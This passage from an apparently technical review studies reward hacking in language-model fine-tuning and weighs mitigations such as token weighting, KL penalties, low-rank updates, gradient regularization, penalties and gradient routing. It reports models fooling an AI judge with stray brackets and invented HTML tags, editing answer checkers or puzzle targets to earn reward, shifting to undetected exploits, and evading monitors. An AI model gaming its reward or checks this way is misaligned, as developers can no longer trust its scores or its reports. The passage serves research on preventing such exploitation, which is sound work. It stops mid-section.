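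In practice, a token can move further even when the derivation penalizes it more strictly. Suppose a response has two tokens, an important one with a weight of 1.5 and another with a weight of 0.5, and training continues until the weighted sum of their log-ratios is 1. If the data required each token to contribute exactly half, the log-ratios would be 0.33 and 1.00, so the important token would move less. But preference labels apply only to whole responses. If we treat the log-ratios as independent parameters, gradient descent moves each one in proportion to its weight, and they reach 0.6 and 0.2. The important token therefore moves further than it would under ordinary DPO, where the weights are equal and both log-ratios would reach 0.5.

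Huang and colleagues' own gradient analysis also shows that tokens with higher weights get larger updates. Their loss probably does not protect those tokens from reward hacking in the way they suggest.

Tightening the penalty would also have drawbacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested a KL penalty in reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the base model's mixture of sound and exploitative answers, which helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, training without the penalty reduced hacking. A strong penalty cancelled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

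The next table compares both methods with ordinary DPO. Each cell gives the score before training, after DPO and after the token-weighted method. The Se-DPO results use preference pairs chosen with the ArmoRM reward model.

| Method and model | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionPO, Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.6 / 17.7 / 20.2 | 9.9 / 38.5 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 6.5 / 6.5 |
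| AttentionPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 / 44.7 / 58.3 | 37.6 / 54.0 / 52.1 | 6.8 / 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Se-DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.6 / 40.8 / 50.6 | 21.4 / 36.2 / 43.3 | 7.9 / 8.2 / 6.9 |

Both methods usually had higher win rates than DPO. These results can't show which advice is right, because the methods choose different tokens and neither paper measured how far the important tokens moved.

Se-DPO's MT-Bench score is a warning sign because it fell one point below the starting model's, even though Se-DPO won more comparisons on the other benchmarks. With preference pairs from another reward model, PairRM, the score fell from 7.9 to 7.4. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low average in that run to reasoning, programming and mathematics, where the model scored 3.9 to 4.6, compared with over 9 for writing. They don't break down the starting model's score, so we can't tell how much each ability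 declined.

The drop could reflect an alignment tax, exploitation of the preference data, or both. Se-DPO's responses were 21% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, but its length-controlled win rate was also 9.2 points higher, so length explains only part of its success there. A version that fixed the credits early in training scored 8.1 on MT-Bench with the ArmoRM pairs, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was barely above DPO's.

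One possible cause is feedback between the credits and the policy. The value |r̂ₜ| measures how far the policy has already moved at a token. If the network gives more credit to tokens where the policy has moved further, any movement caused by an error in the proxy will grow. The network also trains on the same preference loss as the policy, so it has no separate signal for detecting those errors. The smaller models, which used LoRA, did not show the same drop. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.3 with Se-DPO and 7.9 with DPO.

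### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

Some of the largest gains from token selection come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, selected tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next:

Hₜ = −Σⱼ pₜⱼ log pₜⱼ

Here pₜⱼ is the probability of candidate j at position t. Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a single certain one gives zero. Of more than a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions. Most low-entropy tokens completed a word, a piece of code or a formula.

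The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with DAPO. In one version, they used only the gradients from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the results for training on all tokens first, then for training on only the selected tokens.

| Model size | Average of six mathematics tests (%) | AIME 2025, a competition exam (%) | Average response length (tokens) |
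|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 / 54.2 | 25.4 / 26.3 | 4,022 / 5,508 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 / 64.4 | 38.1 / 42.9 | 4,752 / 7,628 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 / 70.7 | 45.6 / 56.7 | 5,849 / 7,227 |

The benefit grew with model size, but three sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend. Training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. On the two larger models, training on the top 10% did slightly worse than training on the top 20%.

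This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason from a small share of its tokens, but not that choosing those tokens saves KL budget. The training had no KL penalty, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence. They suggest instead that the selected tokens help the model explore different solutions. The models also wrote longer responses, which may have helped by giving them more room to reason.

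Entropy is also an imperfect sign that a token is important. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that tokens in failed answers have higher entropy than tokens in successful ones. Choosing the highest-entropy tokens across a batch therefore probably selects more from failed answers, whether or not those tokens caused the failure.

### Training the other tokens under tighter limits

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, kept the low-entropy tokens in training but limited how much training could change them. Their method, Archer, ranks tokens by entropy within each response. They found that with a single threshold for the whole batch, as few as 4.3% of the tokens in a low-entropy response might count as uncertain.

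Archer then sets two limits for each token:

| Limit | Top 20% by entropy | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range, ε | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| KL penalty, β | 0 | 0.001 |

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change relative to the policy that generated the response. If a rewarded token had a probability of 0.20, training stops raising it at 0.30 when ε is 0.5, and at 0.24 when ε is 0.2. The KL penalty limits drift from the reference model over the whole run. Archer therefore lets the probabilities of uncertain tokens change more, which is closer to Se-DPO's stated aim than to AttentionPO's.

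Qwen3-4B averaged 61.6% on six mathematics tests with GRPO, 65.0% with Wang and colleagues' method and 67.1% with Archer. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.3%, 65.3% and 67.9%. To test whether the low-entropy tokens contributed anything, Liu and colleagues removed those tokens' gradients from Archer and left everything else the same. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 67.1% to 66.0%. Training those tokens directly therefore accounted for only a small part of Archer's gain over GRPO.

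Another experiment varied the KL penalty on low-entropy tokens while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 26.6% without the penalty, 29.4% with a penalty of 0.001 and 26.2% with 0.005. Without the penalty, the model's text became more repetitive and training became unstable, while the largest penalty slowed learning. A small KL penalty on these supposedly unimportant tokens was therefore useful, but the experiment didn't test whether it stopped the model from exploiting the reward.

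### What the experiments measured

The papers that introduced TI-DPO, AttentionPO, Se-DPO, high-entropy training and Archer report no direct test of reward hacking. The chat experiments relied on judge models and the mathematics experiments on answer checkers, and a model can exploit either. Liu and colleagues used repetition as a sign of collapse, but it is not a reliable sign of reward hacking, because repetition can damage a model's output without raising its reward and a model can exploit its reward without repeating itself.

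There is more evidence about retained abilities. Yang and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and truthfulness. Across three models, the average MMLU score was 70.0% with TI-DPO, 65.3% with DPO and 64.0% with supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the averages were 73.0%, 69.3% and 68.0%. These results suggest that TI-DPO has a lower alignment tax than DPO, but Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce TI-DPO's gains on chat benchmarks, which is a reason for caution.

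Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on LiveCodeBench, where training on only the high-entropy tokens worked better than training on all of them. The gains therefore extended to another kind of reasoning, but this test doesn't show whether the model kept its factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues say that low-entropy tokens carry factual knowledge and designed Archer to protect them, but they tested it only on mathematics and programming.

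A direct test would train on a flawed proxy and measure the true reward separately. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a set-up for this with number puzzles, using the true reward only to detect hacking. Running the same token-selection methods there would show whether they raise the peak true reward or only reach the same peak with less KL divergence.

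## Does a smaller reach mean less reward hacking?

In principle, restricting an update should reduce reward hacking. A restricted update can reach fewer policies than full training can, and a model can't exploit its reward through a policy that training can't reach.

Wahi proves a version of this for the proxy gap, g(π), which is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. If every policy in class A is also in class B, then

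largest g(π) in A ≤ largest g(π) in B

Every policy in A is also in B, so the largest gap in B is at least as large as the largest gap in A. This applies to masks, because full training could also leave the frozen weights unchanged, and to rank caps, because any change of rank 8 is also possible under a cap of 64. The worst possible exploitation under a mask or a rank cap is therefore never greater than under full training.

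The same reasoning applies to hackability, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines for language models relative to a set of policies. Shrinking the set can remove pairs of policies where moving from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, and it can't create new ones.

Whether a restriction prevents reward hacking depends more on which policies it removes than on how many. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose proxy reward counts only the attic, although three rooms matter equally. The robot can clean any combination of rooms, which gives it eight options. If its battery lasts for only one room, four options remain. The proxy is then no longer hackable, as long as the robot doesn't act at random, because cleaning the attic is as good as anything else it can do. A different restriction could leave only two options, cleaning the attic or cleaning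 the other two rooms, and the proxy would still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that restricting the set of policies makes useful unhackable proxies possible, but their result also has limits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorems as showing that such a proxy exists for almost any finite set of policies, but not for a set that contains every policy close enough to one of its members. The negative result doesn't directly cover language models, because they have far too few parameters to reach every nearby policy, even when training can change all of them. The positive result guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the developers' proxy is one.

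### Distance from the reference model

Wahi also gives a bound based on KL divergence. Suppose the proxy's error on a single response always lies in an interval of width M. Then

|g(π) − g(π_ref)| ≤ M√(KL(π ‖ π_ref)/2)

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M is 2. A policy that has drifted by 0.02 nats can have changed its proxy gap by at most 0.2. At 2 nats the bound is 2, the largest change possible, so the bound gives no information for drifts of 2 nats or more. Best-of-n sampling can reach 2 nats with about 20 samples, and reinforcement learning often goes much further.

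A localized update also doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, even if it trains few weights. Wahi similarly points out that capping the number of edits to a prompt doesn't limit how much the behaviour changes, since one added line can change a model's answers completely.

Even when KL divergence is known, a class of policies that stays closer to the reference model can be more exploitable than one that goes further. In Wahi's counterexample, three responses start with equal probability. All have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1. Each class contains the starting policy and one other:

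| Class | Probabilities in the other policy | KL divergence (nats) | Largest proxy gap in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farther | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.33 |
| Nearer | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The farther policy moves away from the overvalued response, so the largest gap in its class is the starting gap. The nearer policy moves toward that response, and its gap grows by 0.067, where the bound allows at most 0.082 at that distance. Training can therefore use almost all of a small KL budget for exploitation.

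### A restricted policy under two proxies

Wahi's second example has five possible responses and two flawed proxies:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overvalues two responses that the starting policy rarely produces, while proxy B overvalues the response it produces most often. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31.

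A flexible method can give the five responses any probabilities, subject to a KL penalty that gradually weakens. A restricted method can only multiply each starting probability by e^(tf) and rescale. The feature f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five responses, and t must stay between −2 and 2. The restricted method can therefore only shift probability toward one end of the list or the other, and the bound on t limits the size of the shift.

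Under proxy A, the flexible method's true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as the penalty weakens. Best-of-n sampling peaks at 0.68 but then falls further, toward 0.10, as it concentrates on response e. The restricted method ends at 0.603 because it can't concentrate on e. Under proxy B, the same restricted method ends at 0.042, because the exploit was already common and moving toward it was one of the few changes the method could make.

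KL divergence from the starting policy does not reveal this. Under proxy A, the restricted policy ends 1.22 nats from where it started, and its true reward nearly doubles. Under proxy B, it ends only 0.44 nats away, but its true reward falls almost to zero.

The restriction also looks less useful when we compare the two methods at the same proxy reward, which we can calculate from Wahi's numbers:

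| Proxy | Proxy reward | True reward, restricted | True reward, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The flexible method does better in both cases. Under proxy A, the restriction helped only by stopping the optimization early, which a developer could also have done with the flexible method. Five invented responses can't show how often this happens in real models, but they show that an experiment should compare methods at equal proxy reward as well as at the end of training.

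### When an exploit is perpendicular to the protected abilities

Whether gradient projection also slows an exploit depends on the angle between the exploit and the protected abilities.

Let h(θ) be a measure of the exploit, such as the log-probability of the responses that use it. A small parameter change Δθ alters h by about ⟨∇h, Δθ⟩. With gradient g, learning rate η and protected directions uⱼ, the changes are:

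Full step: −η⟨∇h, g⟩

Projected step: −η(⟨∇h, g⟩ − Σⱼ⟨g, uⱼ⟩⟨∇h, uⱼ⟩)

If ∇h is perpendicular to every protected direction, each ⟨∇h, uⱼ⟩ is zero, so the projected step advances the exploit exactly as much as the full step.

Projecting the gradient can leave the growth of an exploit unchanged, as the three-parameter example used earlier to explain OGPSA shows. Its protected directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its gradient is (−2, 1, 2) and its learning rate is 0.01. Suppose the gradient now comes from a flawed proxy reward, and let h measure how much the model exploits that flaw. Suppose also that h rises as the third parameter falls, with ∇h = (0, 0, −1). The full step changes the parameters by (0.02, −0.01, −0.02) and the projected step changes them by (0, 0, −0.02). Both steps raise h by 0.02.

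However, the full step raises the proxy reward by about 0.09, while the projected step raises it by only 0.04. Matching the full step's gain takes 2.25 projected steps, which raise h by 0.045, so the exploit grows more than twice as much with projection for the same proxy reward.

This calculation assumes small steps of plain gradient descent. Projection could slow an exploit that also damages a protected ability, for example if padding every answer with gibberish made the model less helpful on the reference examples. But the model has so many parameters that a direction unrelated to OGPSA's two protected ones would be almost exactly perpendicular to both, so projection would barely change it.

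Protecting abilities and blocking exploits are therefore separate tasks. Blocking exploits requires information about the exploit or about where the proxy is wrong. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses information about the exploit by learning a "shortcut" direction in the model's internal signals and giving less credit to responses that score highly along it.

### Steering toward regions where the proxy is accurate

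Another approach doesn't try to keep the policy close to its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, steers training toward policies for which the proxy is more likely to be right. Training maximizes

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument has three steps:

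1. Penalizing the size of the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the proxy reward.
2. Small parameter changes produce slightly different responses, so at a flat maximum similar responses usually receive similar proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar responses, a proxy that jumps sharply between them must be wrong. Flat maxima avoid these jumps.

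For the third step, the paper proves a lower bound on the reward model's extra Bradley-Terry loss, meaning its loss minus the true reward's loss. Suppose two similar responses differ in true reward by at most 1, but the proxy separates them by more than 3. People would choose the better one at most 73% of the time, while the proxy predicts a rate above 95%. If 20% of the policy's response pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.73)² × 0.2, or about 0.02.

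The second step assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy samples them from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and that the proxy is smooth. The third assumes that true reward never changes abruptly. Language models don't meet these conditions exactly, because text is made of separate tokens and changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. The theory is therefore a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

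In one of these, a Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts. When the gradient became smaller, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses also fell. The researchers then used Qwen2.5 models to compare gradient regularization against a KL penalty and against no regularization. The AlpacaFarm rows show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response, and the other rows show accuracy on GSM8K.

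| Task and model size | No regularization (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
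| GSM8K, AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence on reward hacking, because the researchers could check the true answers. A small Qwen model was given the correct answer and judged each response during training. Without regularization, training cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The researchers saw the smaller trained model fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

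The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable on GSM8K than on AlpacaFarm. The researchers tuned the strength of both penalties for AlpacaFarm, but on GSM8K they used fixed values and gave gradient regularization a higher learning rate. Gradient regularization needs a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters, but this adds little to training time. In one set-up, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

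A sharp maximum is a sign that the proxy is wrong, but Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy can also be wrong when the maximum is flat. If a judge gives extra credit to every confident answer, small changes to the answer have little effect on its score, so the maximum could be flat. Gradient regularization might then favour the exploit. They didn't see this in their experiments.

A related method looks for unreliable scores one response at a time. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how little the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response's reward to the other side of its group's average, so that training would push its probability the opposite way:

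Δ = |reward − group average| / distance of the response's features from the group's average features

The method multiplies a response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both score 0.6 above their group's average, with feature distances of 2 and 12. Dividing 0.6 by each distance gives Δ values of 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 67% of its influence, while the second's influence is multiplied by −1, so training makes that response less likely. Ono and colleagues report higher win rates than competing methods in most of their settings. Their method doesn't limit which parameters change, and it uses only the reward model and the policy's own responses.

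### Training only along trusted directions

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test of whether restricting an update reduces hacking. Its method keeps a few trusted directions and removes the rest, whereas OGPSA removes only a few protected directions from each gradient. To a first approximation, training then makes no progress toward an exploit whose direction is perpendicular to the trusted ones.

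The method works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly on clean supervised data and record how each weight matrix changes.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the K strongest output directions of that change. These form the columns of a matrix U.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each matrix's gradient G with UΛUᵀG, where Λ gives the stronger directions more weight.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole the model could exploit to earn the reward. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole. SAM, one of the methods they compared, is another way of favouring flat regions.

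| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps by exploiting the loophole. With one trusted direction, the model didn't reach that level in 400 steps. With five or ten, it showed no hacking for 200 steps. The paper's batch settings suggest that two passes take about 190 steps, so the table's last column probably stops just before step 200. For five and ten directions, the table shows a delay in hacking but can't show that the method prevents it.

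The delay is still large, and the peak true reward was slightly higher than with ordinary training. But Deng and colleagues don't report the true reward before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the restricted models learned. If their true reward started near 0.5, the restriction may have preserved their ability mainly by stopping them from changing much.

The experiment also doesn't show that the choice of directions matters, because keeping K output directions also limits the rank of the update to K. Comparisons with random directions, ordinary rank-1 LoRA or a lower learning rate would separate the two effects. The method doesn't restrict the input side of each matrix, so a model could still learn to respond to the loophole by writing along a trusted output direction. This might explain why more directions gave less protection.

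Gradient regularization failed here, even though it worked against the AI judge. The loophole may lie in one of the flat but wrong regions that Ackermann and colleagues warned about, since a simple shortcut can keep working when the parameters change slightly. Poor settings could also explain the failure. Deng and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

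### What rank does in reinforcement learning

LoRA is the most common localized update, so its effect on reward hacking matters most in practice. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, suggested early on that LoRA helps guard against reward hacking. They trained LLaMA 7B on AlpacaFarm using rank-8 LoRA and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Removing the KL penalty didn't lower the win rate, which was 47.5% with the penalty and 48.2% without it. They proposed that LoRA already keeps the policy close enough to the reference model without the penalty.

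Their other measurements weaken that explanation. Without the penalty, KL divergence grew to six times what it was with the standard penalty. Overoptimization still occurred with LoRA. As KL divergence increased across the LoRA runs, the win rate rose sharply, peaked between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, and then gradually declined. The researchers also lacked the hardware to train the full model without a KL penalty, so they couldn't test whether LoRA made the penalty less necessary.

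LoRA seemed to preserve factual accuracy. When the models wrote biographies, 39.7% of individual facts were correct before reinforcement learning and 39.4% after LoRA training, compared with 34.5% for a published model with all its parameters trained. But the published model's biographies averaged 248 tokens, compared with 171 for the LoRA model's. Longer biographies may contain more obscure claims, so length could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

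In *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026), the researchers varied the rank while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on difficult mathematics problems:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The full sweep used one random seed, but the researchers repeated the runs at ranks 8, 64 and 256 with a second seed. Rank 64 again worked, at 73.8%, and rank 256 again failed.

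The failure at high rank probably comes from unstable optimization, so it doesn't show that a smaller reach prevents reward hacking. Training all the parameters, which has the greatest reach, scored 77.3% with the same seed and didn't collapse. Doubling the batch size, which halved the number of training steps, made rank 64 fail as well, with an accuracy of 8.7%.

The collapse also shows a limit of Wahi's inclusion result. Every rank-64 update is possible at rank 256, so the larger class contains policies that solve 73% of the problems, but training didn't find them. Similarly, a larger class can contain worse exploits that training never finds. Kazakov and Javat also estimated that the updates effectively used about 14 directions at rank 64 and only 18 at rank 256.

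They didn't measure reward hacking. Their reward mainly checked the final answer, which is also what accuracy measures, so the collapsed models were probably failing to earn the reward rather than exploiting it.

The threshold at rank 128 isn't general either. Kazakov and Javat cite earlier work with the same base model that found no collapse at that rank. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a method that combines a reward with learning from a teacher model. The model's average reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 at every rank tested from 8 to 128.

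A low-rank update can still change a model's behaviour a lot. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the useful change made by reinforcement learning is low-dimensional. It tests this by training a small LoRA adapter on 100 problems to copy the token probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. If a small adapter can learn what that model learned about reasoning, it could presumably learn an exploit too. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models with adapters but no routing learned to hack their rewards.

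### No direct comparison of hacking rates

No published experiment appears to compare hacking rates under full, low-rank and sparse updates with the same model and the same flawed reward. *Countdown-Code* comes close, because it measures hacking and uses both full fine-tuning and LoRA. But it fully fine-tuned its models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and used rank-128 LoRA for those with 7 to 8 billion, so any difference in hacking between the two groups could come from model size instead of the type of update.

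Training one of the smaller models both ways would remove that problem. The existing runs each took at most 60 hours on two GPUs, so the experiment would be practical. It could also include a random parameter mask and a comparison of true rewards at equal proxy reward, to check whether a restriction reduces exploitation or only slows training.

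## When exploitation moves elsewhere, and parameters that can be removed

When developers stop a model from using one exploit, it may earn the same reward through another. This is relocation, a fall in one form of reward exploitation matched by a rise in another. To detect it, researchers have to add up every form of exploitation they know about, including those they did not target.

The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which weights each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), shows how relocation can happen. Suppose a model faces a hard task on which honest solutions and two exploits, A and B, all earn a reward of 1, while failures earn 0. Developers then find a way to detect exploit A and cut its reward to 0. With β = 0.25, the probabilities are:

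| Response | Before training | After training | After training without a reward for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 2% | 21% | 35% |
| Exploit A | 4% | 41% | 1% |
| Exploit B | 2% | 21% | 35% |
| Failure | 92% | 17% | 29% |
| Total exploitation | 6% | 62% | 36% |

Total exploitation falls from 62% to 36%, but exploit B rises from 21% to 35%, so some exploitation is eliminated and some shifts to B. The comparison has to be with training that still rewards A, because B becomes much more common even then.

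A developer who can detect only exploit A would see exploitation fall from 41% to 1% and might think the problem was almost solved. Because exploit B isn't measured, the developer would see the same fall whether B had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Removing one bias from a reward

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when developers correct a reward for a single bias, such as a preference for long answers. They compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, checking whether the true reward has changed and whether any other unwanted feature, such as overconfidence, has become more or less common.

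| Change in true reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually test a corrected reward on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward. They construct four reference models for which every such score is identical, although training leads to a different outcome for each. The scores don't reflect this difference because the trained policy writes responses unlike those in the fixed set. Measuring the true reward and the unwanted features on the policies' own responses reveals the outcome, but only for the features that were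 measured.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, with 0, 4 or 8 points of reward subtracted for every 100 tokens and four training runs at each setting. As the penalty grew, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. It is less clear that the model was exploiting a preference for confidence, because shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning and qualifications.

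Few studies collect the evidence needed to detect substitution. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to establish success by the reviewers' definition. Twelve found that the trained policy's responses improved, but did not report how a stated list of other unwanted features changed. The same concern applies to localized updates. For example, ConfPO's higher win rates on Llama-3-Base came with much longer responses.

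Correcting the reward for known exploits can also lead a model to find new ones. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They collected the exploits that appeared and retrained the reward model with about 15,000 added preference pairs favouring responses without them. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on its test set as the original (78.6% versus 78.5%). When they trained a policy on it, the quality score again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The exploits in this run were "mostly different" from the earlier ones.

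Their own method, Dynalize, updates the penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model searches 32 recent responses for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty at a time, and a smaller model then checks every response for every pattern on the list. At the end of training, replies contained fewer than two of the listed patterns on average, compared with more than four after ordinary training. This count favours Dynalize, because the patterns came from its own run and the model that counted them had also applied the penalties. But scores on an outside benchmark, MindEval, also improved, from 3.39 to 3.84, so any exploitation that moved elsewhere had not cancelled the benefit.

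### Penalties that worked

Penalties can also work well when developers can detect every exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with a program that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the answer. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle under the original rules. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by weakening the checker or changing the puzzle.

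The researchers tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had first trained on about 15,600 demonstrations written by a stronger model. Of these demonstrations, 1.2% contained exploits. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning raised the exploitation rate to 96%. Subtracting 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward for an exploit brought the rate below 20%, and the true reward continued to improve. Larger penalties worked better.

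The penalties also reduced exploitation on HumanEval and LeetCode, two sets of programming problems outside the training environment. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited them fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. In the original environment, removing the exploits from the demonstrations before any training worked even better than the penalties. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method tested.

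The penalties left the model no undetected exploit to switch to. It could earn the proxy reward without solving the puzzle only by changing something in the files besides the answer, and a simple comparison with the originals could detect any such change.

A narrower detector might have failed, because different models used different exploits. In its most probable responses, the 7-billion-parameter model exploited the task only by changing the checker. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without the demonstrations changed the puzzle's target every time instead, so a detector that looked only for changes to the checker would have missed all of its exploits.

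*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor sometimes produced honest behaviour and sometimes produced behaviour that evaded the monitor.

### Early gradient routing

Gradient routing uses a detector differently. Instead of changing the reward, it changes which parameters learn from each example. Cloud and colleagues used this to make unwanted behaviour removable in a three-step procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

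1. Add new neurons to the network.
2. During training, direct the updates from unwanted examples mainly to those neurons.
3. Delete the neurons, then briefly train on wanted data to repair any damage.

They tested the procedure on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted examples were stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than training without the labelled ones did. But the model also became worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data they routed.

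A small reinforcement learning experiment came closer to reward hacking. An agent on a grid was meant to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward distinguished between the two in only some episodes, and the agent could observe which ones. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost in those episodes but to seek it out in the others when it was nearby.

The researchers used gradient routing to train one part of the network on episodes known to end at the diamond and another on those known to end at the ghost. Episodes with an unknown ending could update both parts. The diamond part alone then outperformed the other practical methods, even when the reward could identify only 1% of the squares. But the network had only 273,000 parameters, and Cloud and colleagues warned that the method depends on the remaining part behaving coherently by itself.

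Anthropic later built on gradient routing with GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which uses one training run to approximate several models, each trained on differently filtered data.

### How GRAFT works

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) introduced GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which applies the idea to reward hacking in language models. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two equal-sized sets of neurons to every feed-forward block. The "retain" set is meant to learn the task, and the "forget" set is meant to learn the exploits. Together, the two sets increase the parameter count of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by about 0.7%.

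Training works as follows:

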